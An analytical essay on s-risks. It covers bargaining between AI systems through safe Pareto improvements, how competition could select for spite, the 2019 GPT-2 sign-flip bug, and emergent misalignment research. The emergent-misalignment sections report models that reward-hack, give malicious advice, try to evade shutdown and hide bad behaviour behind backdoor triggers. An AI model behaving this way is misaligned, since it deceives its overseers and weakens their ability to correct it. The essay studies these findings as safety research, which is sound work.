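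Formally, let Π(*G*) be the outcome when the delegates play game *G*, and let *u* give each party's payoff. A new game *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if *u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) for every party with certainty. Instead of requiring an estimate of how likely war is, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is believable only if the delegates care about the new payoffs, which the parliaments could encourage by paying the commissions according to those payoffs.

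Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) under these assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the parties can give their delegates entirely new options and set the result of each combination of choices.

Later work extends the idea to more situations. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies SPIs that rely on commitments the parties can verify afterwards. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the parties destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or make insurance-like contracts with an outsider. In the paper's experiments, these methods did substantially better than earlier ones. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the reasoning to a third party,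 such as a friend of both players, who chooses which game they will play but can't tell how they will play it.

### Would each agent agree to one?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is better for everyone if everyone adopts it, but that doesn't show that each agent would choose to. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers agents that act through computer programs that can read each other's code. It proposes that the programs renegotiate. Each program first bargains exactly as it would have otherwise. If this leads to conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, they look for an outcome that both agents prefer to the conflict.

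In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50 per cent share. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Renegotiation leaves both demands unchanged but replaces the doomsday device with an ordinary struggle for control, which is still a conflict but a much less destructive one.

The agents might disagree about what should replace the conflict, which would leave them with the same problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each agent name a set of acceptable fallbacks. An agent can safely include outcomes that give its rival no more than the rival would get by conceding completely, because the rival then gains nothing by provoking a conflict. Under certain assumptions, each agent has a reason of its own to include such outcomes, and neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely.

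In the threat game, this would limit the target's loss to 2 instead of 100, but it wouldn't guarantee a good deal. For example, two countries that both demand all of a territory might avoid war and each end up with none of it.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that agents choose their programs independently, can check how a rival would have responded to a different program, and don't expect to be punished for offering a fallback. DiGiovanni has also acknowledged a flaw in one of the algorithms, which offers a fallback even to a rival that renegotiates more aggressively, so the rival has little to lose by being aggressive. He thinks a conditional offer would probably solve this but has not confirmed it formally. The result is therefore evidence that agents could have reasons to avoid the worst conflicts, but weaker evidence that real AI systems will avoid them.

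His agenda gives several reasons why an agent might decline an SPI. One is that its rivals might demand more once conflict is less harmful, much as insurance can make people careless. Suppose a rival would demand 50 per cent if a clash meant war, but 60 per cent if it meant a harmless substitute. The agent may then be better off refusing the SPI.

A natural remedy is to require an agent to make the same demands whether or not its rival joins the SPI. But the agent in this example could meet that requirement by demanding 60 per cent from everyone, even though it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known in advance that the rival wouldn't join. Some researchers therefore want a stricter rule, under which the agent demands only what it would have demanded with that knowledge. DiGiovanni isn't sure the stricter rule is necessary.

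Agents might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), or opt out to look aggressive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research page lists such signalling among the obstacles.

Oesterheld himself has raised a more basic problem, which is that an SPI is guaranteed to beat only the default it starts from. The target in the threat game would do even better if it could convince everyone that it never gives in, because it would then lose nothing rather than 1.8. It might try that instead of adopting a surrogate goal. If the threatener had already committed to carrying out its threat, the result would be the loss of 100 that the surrogate goal was meant to prevent.

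Developers could also rule out SPIs by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that, as a precaution, forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. Still, a system with bad values might look for ways to misuse any exception.

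DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models endorse hasty commitments, overlook an SPI that would clearly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) roughly describes which failures are bad enough to count as unambiguous. So far he has mainly anecdotal evidence that models reason poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. He concedes that clear failures may be rare and that results from today's models may not apply to later ones.

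### Would AI systems avoid conflict without this work?

The Center on Long-Term Risk made conflict between AI systems a research priority in its 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Clifton and colleagues describe the case for such agendas as resting on the premises that conflict between AGIs could destroy a great deal of value and that work aimed specifically at conflict is a good way to prevent this. They assume the first premise and examine the second.

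One objection is that capable AI systems won't need human help to avoid conflict. War is wasteful, and a system intelligent enough to wage a catastrophic one should also be able to find a better deal, including any SPI that humans could have suggested. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but he argues that the stakes are high enough to justify work on making this more likely.

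Intelligence may not be enough to prevent conflict. A system might learn to build weapons before it learns to bargain well, or keep bargaining habits from its training that it has never examined. It might also make a binding commitment while inexperienced that becoming more intelligent later wouldn't undo. Even two highly intelligent bargainers could disagree about what a fair split is, because there may be no uniquely rational answer. This last problem is the hardest to dismiss because it can arise without either side making a mistake.

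Another objection is that one AI system may become so powerful that it has no rivals. That would remove most of the risk from threats, though not the risk that the winner causes suffering as a by-product or deliberately. But the period before one system wins could be especially dangerous, because a rival that expects to be powerless next year has the same reason to attack now as B had in the commitment problem example. Clifton and colleagues also mention conflict with other civilisations, which a single winner on Earth wouldn't prevent. Someone who thinks a single winner is very likely should still give threats much less weight than someone who expects many competing systems.

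A further objection is that ordinary alignment work might be sufficient. If every AI system tries to do what its overseers want, and the overseers don't want a catastrophic war, the systems should avoid one. Clifton and colleagues describe several ways in which this could fail:

- Developers might commit themselves early to a design that can't make or verify the commitments needed for peace.
- An AI system might gradually distort its overseers' preferences without meaning to.
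- A catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them.

Successful alignment could also make threats of suffering more useful, because a rival that is indifferent to suffering could use them against a compassionate system. Alignment would protect against such threats only if the rival was also aligned or the compassionate system was prepared for them.

Work on conflict might still help if alignment fails. Clifton and colleagues suggest that even rough changes to an AI system's training data could make the system less spiteful or less willing to take risks, if the changes take effect before it learns to behave well just to get through training.

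## AI systems that acquire harmful aims in training

The AI systems in those disputes used suffering only as leverage. Training could also produce a system that seeks suffering for its own sake, even if its developers didn't intend it. This possibility is one motive for the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which treats a misaligned system that is indifferent to people as preferable to a malicious one. An indifferent system might kill everyone, but a malicious one could have a reason to keep its victims alive.

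### Near misses

Most goals an AI system could acquire have nothing to do with minds. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips might cause suffering as a by-product, but the suffering itself would not serve that goal. A system that aims to promote welfare has to represent what makes a life go well or badly, and it may also aim to create a great many living beings. An error in one detail of that representation could affect all of them.

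Tomasik gives two toy cases on the website Reducing Suffering. In SignFlip, a system contains a function, V, that perfectly describes human values and gives better worlds a higher number. A cosmic ray reverses the sign, so the system maximizes −V and fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people consider worst. MisconfiguredMinds is an example of the mistaken idea of happiness discussed earlier. A system meant to create happy creatures fills the universe with severely mentally ill ones.

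SignFlip would be far worse, because the system would be searching for the worst possible world, but it also seems easier to prevent. Error-correcting memory can correct bit flips caused by cosmic rays, and several teams could specify the values independently and compare the results. Human slips are harder to rule out. In 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff called a hackers' email "legitimate" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The typo did harm because it reversed his meaning, which gibberish would not have done.

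Even a very unlikely SignFlip could account for most expected suffering. Suppose the default future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and SignFlip would produce all of it. SignFlip would then add more expected suffering than the default future if its probability were above about one in a million. Tomasik calls this kind of calculation simplistic, and nobody knows how likely SignFlip is or what fraction of the possible suffering the default future would contain.

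He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than complete misses. A system with roughly human values might at least avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maker would have no qualms about running painful simulations that helped it make paperclips. (Whether alignment research makes near misses more likely on balance is a separate question.)

### The sign error of 2019

Something similar to SignFlip has happened on a small scale. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues describe training a language model with 774 million parameters to continue text in a positive style. People repeatedly chose the best of four continuations. Training then raised the score *r* − *βK*, where *r* estimates how highly people would rate the text, *K* measures how far the model has drifted from its original, natural-sounding writing, and *β*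 sets the penalty for drifting.

A change to the code reversed the sign of the whole score and then reversed the sign of the penalty again, so the model was in effect maximizing −*r* − *βK*. This trained it to write fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. Without the second reversal, the score would have been −*r* + *βK*, which rewards drift as well as bad ratings and would usually lead to gibberish. The raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even in response to innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

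The case shows that experienced researchers can make this kind of error, and that the resulting model can write fluent text that is thoroughly bad. Careful rating made the outcome worse, because the model learned to produce the text that raters correctly marked low. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that any rater should have been able to stop the training run, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

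The 2019 bug is much weaker evidence about s-risks. The model only wrote text, and it couldn't resist when the researchers corrected the bug. Its "worst" text was whatever scored lowest on one rating scale, which depended largely on a rule about explicit content. If raters gave their lowest marks to unhelpful answers, a reversed system would be useless, and its developers would soon notice. A reversed system would create an s-risk only if the reversed measure tracked suffering and the system became powerful before anyone found the error. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum question prompted by the 2019 case, asks whether such outcomes need a "negative miracle". The bug makes an accidental reversal seem less improbable, but it doesn't change the likelihood of the other two conditions.

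Developers could in principle make some sign errors harmless. Suppose *U* scores worlds from 0 to 1, and *X* is a trivial switch that the system can set to 1 or −1. A system that maximizes *X* × *U* sets *X* to 1 and seeks the best world. If an error makes it minimize *X* × *U* instead, it sets *X* to −1 and seeks the same world. But this wouldn't help with an error inside *U*, and nobody knows how to write down *U* for a real system.

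### How competition could select for spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), call an agent spiteful if it wants, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. Vengefulness and hostility to a particular group count as spite, but punishment that serves only to deter does not.

Spite makes conflict more likely, because a spiteful agent minds a war less if its rival suffers too. In the earlier dispute between A and B over something worth 100, any split that gave A between 70 and 90 was better for both than war. If each side subtracts half of the other's gain from its own, that range shrinks to between about 77 and 83. If each resents the other's gain as much as it values its own, the only split that is no worse than war for either side gives A 80 and B 20, and with any more spite on both sides, no split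 is acceptable to both.

Economists have studied how such preferences might evolve. In their models, agents rationally pursue whatever they want, but selection depends on their material success. An invented example shows how selection can favor spite. Two companies each choose how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their combined output, and each company earns the price times its own output. A "spiteful" company resents its rival's earnings as much as it values its own.

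| | Output | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies are selfish | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| The first is spiteful and the second knows it | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| The first is spiteful and the second doesn't know | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 |
| Both are spiteful | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

The spiteful company floods the market. A rival that expects this cuts its own output, which leaves the spiteful company better off than if it had been selfish. The rival cuts back because the more one company produces, the less the other gains by producing more, a property called strategic substitution. Macé and colleagues cite some models in which this property favours spite, and others in which selection doesn't favour spite if agents can't observe each other's preferences. The third row shows why, since hidden spite only costs the company money.

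Two very spiteful companies earn nothing, so selection wouldn't push spite that far. If the companies can see each other's preferences, spite in this example is stable when each company values a loss to its rival one third as much as an equal gain for itself. Both then earn 13.5, less than two selfish companies would.

The analogy with AI holds only if systems compete during training, can detect their rivals' goals, and develop different goals rather than just different tactics. A simpler mechanism doesn't depend on how rivals react. Suppose an agent can either gain 1 point or give up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. Gaining a point is better if developers select agents by their own scores, but harming the rival is better if they select agents by their lead, because it creates a lead of 2 instead of 1. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest selecting agents on absolute performance and replacing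 zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills.

Spite could also come from imitation. People often retaliate when it gains them nothing, and a model trained on their behaviour might learn to value the harm itself. Learning to deter others in training carries a similar risk. If a threat of extreme punishment always works, no agent ever has to carry it out, so training never corrects the punishment's severity.

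Macé and colleagues think work against spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. They worry most that rivals might offer worse deals to a well-meaning AI that seems less spiteful, but they expect this effect to be small.

### Testing whether competitive games make models spiteful

Researchers already train language models on *constant-sum* games, in which the two players' total reward is fixed, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In *SPIRAL* (2025), for example, a model plays zero-sum games against itself to improve its reasoning.

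The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes models spiteful in other situations. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes this work as not yet published. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) names five publications from the center's work on personas in the first half of the year, but none of them is about these experiments, and neither are any of the 2026 papers on the center's research page. The lack of a publication isn't evidence that the experiments found nothing, but it means they can't yet be cited in support of the theory.

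Experiments on related questions give mixed hints. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning among several agents made language models opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced commercial ones. This behavior was selfish, since the models profited from it. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), a model trained to compete in negotiations learned the odd convention of stating in its proposals what the other player should receive. This worked against copies of itself but not against GPT-4, so the model seems to have learned a narrow trick rather than a general attitude.

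*Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on purely numerical games with moral rewards reduced a model's harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated settings. Training on other games might likewise make a model more harmful in unrelated settings. But the reduction appeared only with repeated public goods games, in which a group shares the benefits of contributions, and not with games of reciprocity between pairs. It also depended on matching the game's difficulty to the model's ability.

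A direct test would have to separate spite from punishment. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a game that is close to such a test. Two players start with 100 points each. The model gives 50 to its partner, learns that the partner gave nothing back, and can then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. A model that does this may simply be punishing selfishness. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) illustrates the difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen it, but capuchins were equally likely to do so whenever the partner had more food, regardless of how it got it.

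Researchers could test for spite by letting a model give up some of its own reward to hurt a partner who had been generous and whom it would never meet again. If models trained on constant-sum games did this more often than models given the same amount of cooperative training, that would be good evidence that competition can select for spite in language models.

### Emergent misalignment

The Center on Long-Term Risk now focuses on *personas*, bundles of correlated character traits that a language model displays. Models learn from text in which certain traits tend to occur together, as dark traits do in people. Training that rewards one trait might therefore bring out other, unrewarded traits.

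The main evidence comes from an experiment that Betley, Tan and colleagues published in 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. Although the training examples were all about code, the models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively when asked about other subjects. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues report misaligned answers in as many as 50 per cent of cases, though the same model could sometimes behave well and sometimes badly.

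Several controls narrow down the cause:

- When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. Writing flawed code was therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent intention mattered.
- *Jailbroken* models, which accept harmful requests, behaved differently from the models trained on insecure code. The hostility was therefore more than a general loss of restraint.
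- Models trained to write insecure code only after a particular trigger were misaligned only when the trigger was present. A developer who didn't know the trigger could test such a model and find nothing wrong.

Later experiments used training data that looks even less dangerous. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) collected more than a thousand examples of *reward hacking* on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. After training on these examples, four models also cheated in new settings, for instance by choosing less knowledgeable graders. One of them, GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown.

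In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anders Cairns Woodruff trained models only on statements of unpopular taste in areas such as music and architecture. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on the questions from the original emergent misalignment study. Further comparisons suggested that the unpopularity of the tastes was the cause, perhaps because the model associates unusual tastes with antisocial people. Screening training data for harmful content wouldn't have caught this dataset.

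All these researchers chose the examples their models learned from, but developers usually let models discover behaviour through reinforcement learning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models trained this way often learn to exploit loopholes without being told to. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi discusses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. The model became misaligned in ways other than cheating, too. Safety training on ordinary chat made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes actions rather than just answering.

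*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a different outcome for two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, which reliably learned to cheat on a large set of coding tasks but didn't become egregiously misaligned. A commenter on the paper suggests two possible reasons. Safety training may have separated cheating from malice in these models, or recent training text may contain so many examples of coding assistants that cheat without being evil that models no longer associate cheating with villains. Another possibility raised there is that the misalignment exists but shows up only in contexts resembling the training tasks.

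If the second explanation is correct, the problem could become less serious over time, because the character that a model associates with cheating would depend on what people have written about AI. Results from older models would also be a poor guide to newer ones.

### Inoculation prompting

The security class example suggests a remedy, which is to give the model an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) call this *inoculation prompting*. They train the model on data that includes an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

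In the simplest test, every answer in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the aim was to teach the model only the capitals. During training, the model was given the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Afterwards, without the instruction, it wrote in capitals but in English. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general habits less.

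The same method reduced emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. It also helped against hidden triggers and *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output even though they aren't obvious there. In the Anthropic experiment, telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable removed the broader misalignment, although the model still learned to hack. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* describes similar work by the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which researchers make a model's persona worse during training so that it will be better later.

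Inoculation has side effects, though. Riché and Warncke (2026) examined seven set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and found that part of the apparent benefit can come from the fixed wording of the instruction. The model may link everything it learns to that wording, so that good traits also weaken once the instruction is gone. Varying the wording across examples brought back the good traits, but also some of the bad ones.

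The method can also create a hidden trigger, because prompts that resemble the training instruction may still bring out the unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by leaving the instruction out of examples they were confident were safe. When these examples made up only 5 per cent of the data, they repeated them to fill a quarter of the training positions, and the trait leaked no more than in a model trained on clean data.

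Inoculation also can't remove a trait that no prompt can bring out. *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* (2026), another paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, instead proposes training a small detachable component to have the bad trait, attaching it while the model learns its main task, and then discarding it. In tests on nine set-ups and five model families, this gave better trade-offs than inoculation prompting between keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

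These methods are most useful when developers know which trait they want to suppress. A developer training a model on unpopular musical tastes, for example, would have had little reason to inoculate it against malice.

### From hostile answers to a lasting wish for suffering

A model that tells someone to poison her husband may be continuing the conversation in the voice of a fictional villain, so the answer doesn't show that the model wants anyone to die. The share of misaligned answers measures only how often the model gives them. A wish to cause harm should also affect what the model does when causing harm means giving up something else. The Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing this than the others, because the misbehaviour appeared in tasks where the model could take actions.

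Many of the reported answers also concern power rather than suffering. A system that wants to rule people or avoid shutdown is dangerous, but it might be indifferent to their pain. The traits relevant to agential s-risks are those in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, such as sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness. To link emergent misalignment to these traits, researchers would need to show that a misaligned model gives up points, time or success at its task to make someone suffer, even when this gains it no power.

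The models' inconsistency is further evidence against a settled aim. An agent that wanted suffering would presumably pursue it in more than half of its answers, unless it was hiding its intentions. The experiment with triggers shows that bad behaviour can stay hidden, but it does not show that the model had chosen to conceal a goal, because the researchers had trained it to behave differently when the trigger was present.

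The hardest question is whether a hostile persona would last. Macé and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. A system's early motives might become its final goals, which it would then protect from change, so even a short period of bad training could matter a great deal. Alternatively, the final goals might depend only on what the whole training process rewards, so later training could remove an early persona. Misalignment persisted in agentic tasks after safety training on chats, which is some evidence that such a persona would last, but that training may have been too narrow. More varied safety training was effective in the same experiment.

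The experiments so far give developers good reason not to assume that harmless-looking data will produce a harmless character, but much less reason to expect a system that wants suffering for its own sake. Such a system would be more plausible if ordinary training, without examples chosen by researchers, produced models that gave up rewards to hurt blameless partners and kept doing so after varied safety training. It would be less plausible if more capable models lost their hostile personas after a little ordinary training, or if they kept producing hostile text but never gave up anything to harm anyone.

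## How to compare the classes

Anyone who works on s-risks has to decide which class to focus on for the next year. Baumann calls the distribution of expected future suffering an open question, and asks other researchers to find out which types contain most of it and which are easiest to influence. Ranking the classes is worthwhile only if suffering is concentrated enough for the choice to make a large difference.

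### The worst-case premise

DiGiovanni puts this condition as a premise that makes two claims, and credits the second to Gloor:

- A fairly small set of factors, which people today can influence to some extent, accounts for a large share of expected future suffering.
- Turning the worst futures into the typical one would remove many times more suffering than turning the typical future into one without any.

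An invented example shows how the second claim could be true. Suppose the typical future has a 99 per cent chance and contains 10 units of suffering, while a terrible future has a 1 per cent chance and contains a million. Abolishing all suffering in the typical future would remove 9.9 expected units. Ensuring that the typical future happens instead of the terrible one would remove about 10,000. Even cutting the terrible future's chance from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent would remove about 100, ten times as much as abolishing all suffering in the typical future.

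DiGiovanni gives two arguments for the second claim. One is that if no s-risk occurs, later generations will probably end most severe suffering anyway. Health and life satisfaction have improved, people have come to care about more kinds of beings, and cultivated meat may end the demand for farmed animals. Preventing a bad lock-in is therefore more urgent than abolishing severe suffering, which could be done later. This argument is fairly convincing for human diseases and poverty but weaker for animals, since farmers killed more of them every decade while human lives were improving.

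The other argument is that the universe seems to contain very little suffering compared with what it could hold. As far as anyone knows, no civilisation has yet settled space and filled it with minds that suffer, so suffering could increase far more than it could decrease. That shows how bad the worst futures could be, but not how likely they are.

Someone can also reject either claim. If suffering has hundreds of unrelated causes, no small set of factors will account for most of it. DiGiovanni compares this to mental illness. If most mental illnesses have no common root, someone who wants to promote mental health has to choose among treatments for many separate conditions. People who reject the second claim have a reason to work on suffering that already exists, for which there is direct evidence.

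The second claim also depends on what a typical future looks like. If most advanced civilisations would run their economies on software that suffers because it is cheap, then the typical future is itself an s-risk, and improving it could matter as much as avoiding something worse. So people who expect most futures to contain mass suffering as a by-product have less reason to focus on the extremes than people who expect most futures to be fairly good.

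### How much suffering lies in the worst outcomes

Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) turns the premise into something one could measure, at least in principle: the share of expected suffering that comes from the worst 1, 5 or 10 per cent of outcomes. He suggests treating the amount of future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as which values are powerful and how well different groups cooperate. A product of that kind tends towards a *lognormal distribution*, in which a number called σ (sigma) controls how far apart the outcomes are. An outcome one standard deviation worse than the median contains *e*^σ times as much suffering, where *e* is about 2.72. The shares follow from σ:

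| σ | One standard deviation multiplies suffering by | Share from the worst 1% of outcomes | Share from the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 37% | 76% |
| 3 | 20 | 75% | 96% |

Nobody knows σ for future suffering, so Baumann looks at how concentrated other bad things are. A few wars cause a large share of all war deaths, and natural disasters follow a similar pattern. People give the worst cases extra attention, but within limits. They prepare for severe earthquakes but not for one that kills half the population, and police forces spend much, but not all, of their budget on the worst crimes. Baumann concludes that common sense gives moderate support to a focus on extremes. He sees no strong reason to think that future suffering is very different, and doubts that outcomes span more than about six orders of magnitude.

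On Baumann's own lognormal model, though, six orders of magnitude would be a wide range. If it covers the middle 95 per cent of outcomes, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1 per cent account for almost nine tenths of expected suffering. If it covers the middle 99.7 per cent, σ is about 2.3 and the worst 1 per cent account for about half. Either figure supports the premise more strongly than Baumann does. But he calls the model only plausible, and a physical or social limit on how bad things can get would reduce the share of the worst outcomes.

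He would also rather compare the states that civilisation might settle into, and ask how much suffering we should expect from each. He warns against using the distribution of total suffering. That total might vary enormously because we don't know how large the universe is, and no one can change the universe's size.

### Are s-risks too improbable to matter?

The premise fails if the worst futures are improbable enough. In the example with a million units, abolition in the typical future would be the better aim if the probability of the terrible future fell below about one in 100,000.

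Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give a general reason to expect few terrible futures. They compare what future agents will want with what we would want after long reflection. The two could largely agree, be unrelated, or be opposed, so that future agents would seek exactly what we think bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider opposition very unlikely, because hardly any of the countless possible goals are the reverse of ours.

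This is an argument against one kind of agential s-risk, in which powerful agents value suffering for its own sake. It does much less to rule out incidental s-risks, since agents with unrelated goals might still find suffering minds useful, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves say that such side effects could be devastating. The argument also assumes that agents draw their goals from all possible goals. That isn't true of a near miss, where developers train a system to care about welfare but get its goals slightly wrong. Finally, Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether the future will contain more good than bad. Even if they are right that it will, it could still contain an s-risk.

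80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks are very unlikely, with a probability "much lower" than that of human extinction, but gives no figure. The guess covers only outcomes worse than extinction. The organisation also thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far, if only because it may contain many more individuals, and a wider definition would count that as an s-risk. Much of the apparent disagreement about probability may therefore come from people using "s-risk" to mean different things.

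That profile dates from September 2022, and 80,000 Hours' s-risk pages include no newer one. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) placed s-risks among its "emerging priorities", problems that are more speculative but could become critical as AI develops. S-risks were still on that list in 2026. The listing is a judgement about priority, so it doesn't show that anyone has revised the probability estimate.

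The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies to people who would ignore s-risks altogether. Some philosophers think it rational to treat extremely small probabilities as zero, because otherwise a stranger could talk you out of your savings by promising an infinite reward. *Non-Negligible* grants that this might be reasonable, but points out that any cut-off, such as one in a million or one in a trillion, looks arbitrary. It then argues that s-risks are probably above any sensible cut-off, because there are many separate routes to them, the underlying mechanisms have all caused mass suffering before, and both technology and the number of sentient beings may keep growing.

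The possibility of many separate routes to an s-risk, as in the earlier example of ten routes at 1 per cent each, is a reason not to judge scenarios one at a time. This matters most for anyone who ignores risks below a cut-off probability. With a cut-off of one in a million, they would ignore 100 unrelated routes at one in two million each, although the combined chance is about one in 20,000. But many of the real routes depend on conscious software or on a civilisation that spreads through space, and routes that share a requirement all fail if it is never met. The argument therefore can't show how likely s-risks are.

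DiGiovanni doesn't claim that s-risks are highly probable either, and expects the worst of them to be much less likely than extinction. None of these authors gives a numerical probability for s-risks, either overall or by class. Tomasik's 70 per cent, mentioned earlier, is about the net effect of space colonisation instead. Any probability given for incidental or agential s-risks is therefore an illustration unless somebody explains where it comes from.

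### Six yardsticks and one formula

Six things affect how much good a person can do by working on a class:

- how probable its s-risks are
- how many victims they would have
- how intense the suffering would be
- how much effort can change
- how many people already work on the problem
- how soon the chance to act will close

Most of this fits into a simple product. The value of one more unit of effort (a year of one researcher's work, say) is

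*value = p × s × f*

where *p* is the probability of the s-risk, *s* is its severity if it occurs, and *f* is the fraction of the expected suffering that the unit of effort removes. Severity combines the number of victims, the intensity of their suffering and how long it lasts. The last three yardsticks all affect *f*.

Neglect raises *f* because the first people to work on a problem can take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on s-risks. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number who work on AI alignment and control at about 1,000. The gap overstates how neglected s-risks are, because some work with other aims also reduces them. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarisation, which many people try to reduce for reasons unrelated to s-risks. The s-risk estimate also doesn't separate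 the classes, so it can't show that one is more neglected than another. Adding a bonus for neglect after allowing for it in estimating *f* would count the same advantage twice.

Timing matters because work done after a lock-in can't reduce the risk. In a 2022 survey cited by DiGiovanni, machine-learning researchers gave a median date of 2059 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey predates several years of rapid progress, so people who work on AI's goals may have less time than that. Help for animals on distant planets can wait, but values that forbid it could be locked in much sooner.

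Timing can also change which class to work on first without changing how the classes rank. Suppose work on digital labour would be equally useful at any time in the next 50 years, but work on AI systems' bargaining habits would be useful only in the next 10. Someone who will eventually do both should start with bargaining, even if a year of work on digital labour is worth somewhat more, because the work on digital labour will be just as useful after those 10 years.

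The formula also reflects the low priority of natural s-risks, since *f* is close to zero for animals that nobody can reach.

### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. One unit of severity is the suffering in a typical incidental s-risk.

| | Incidental | Agential |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (*p*) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Severity (*s*) | 1 | 20 |
| Expected suffering (*p* × *s*) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
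| Fraction removed by one unit of effort (*f*) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Suffering removed (*p* × *s* × *f*) | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

Choosing between the classes by expected suffering alone would give the wrong answer here. Agential s-risks contain twice as much expected suffering, even though they are ten times less likely. But a unit of effort removes four times as large a fraction of incidental s-risks as of agential ones, so it does twice as much good when directed at incidental s-risks.

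The result is fragile. Doubling any one of the three agential inputs would produce a tie, whether that meant a probability of 1 per cent, a severity of 40, or a fraction removed of 1 per cent. No one can currently estimate these quantities to within a factor of two.

Severity is more uncertain than probability, though. Two people might put the probability of an agential s-risk at 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent, a factor of 50 apart, but they could easily differ by a factor of thousands on its severity. The formula also uses the *average* severity, which a small chance of something extreme can dominate. Suppose the best guess for the severity of an agential s-risk is 20, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it would be 2,000. The average is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 218. A unit of effort now removes about 0.0055, more than five times the figure for incidental s-risks, so the ranking has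 reversed because of a one-in-ten guess about a case that nobody has studied.

But high severity can't make up for an *f* of zero. Baumann notes that some scenarios may contain so much suffering because that suffering is hard to prevent. For example, a tyrant with an obedient superintelligence would be terrible partly because no one could stop him once he was in power. Two people who agree about *p* and *s* can therefore still disagree about what to do. They will learn more from comparing their estimates of what a year of work could achieve than from repeating how bad each class would be.

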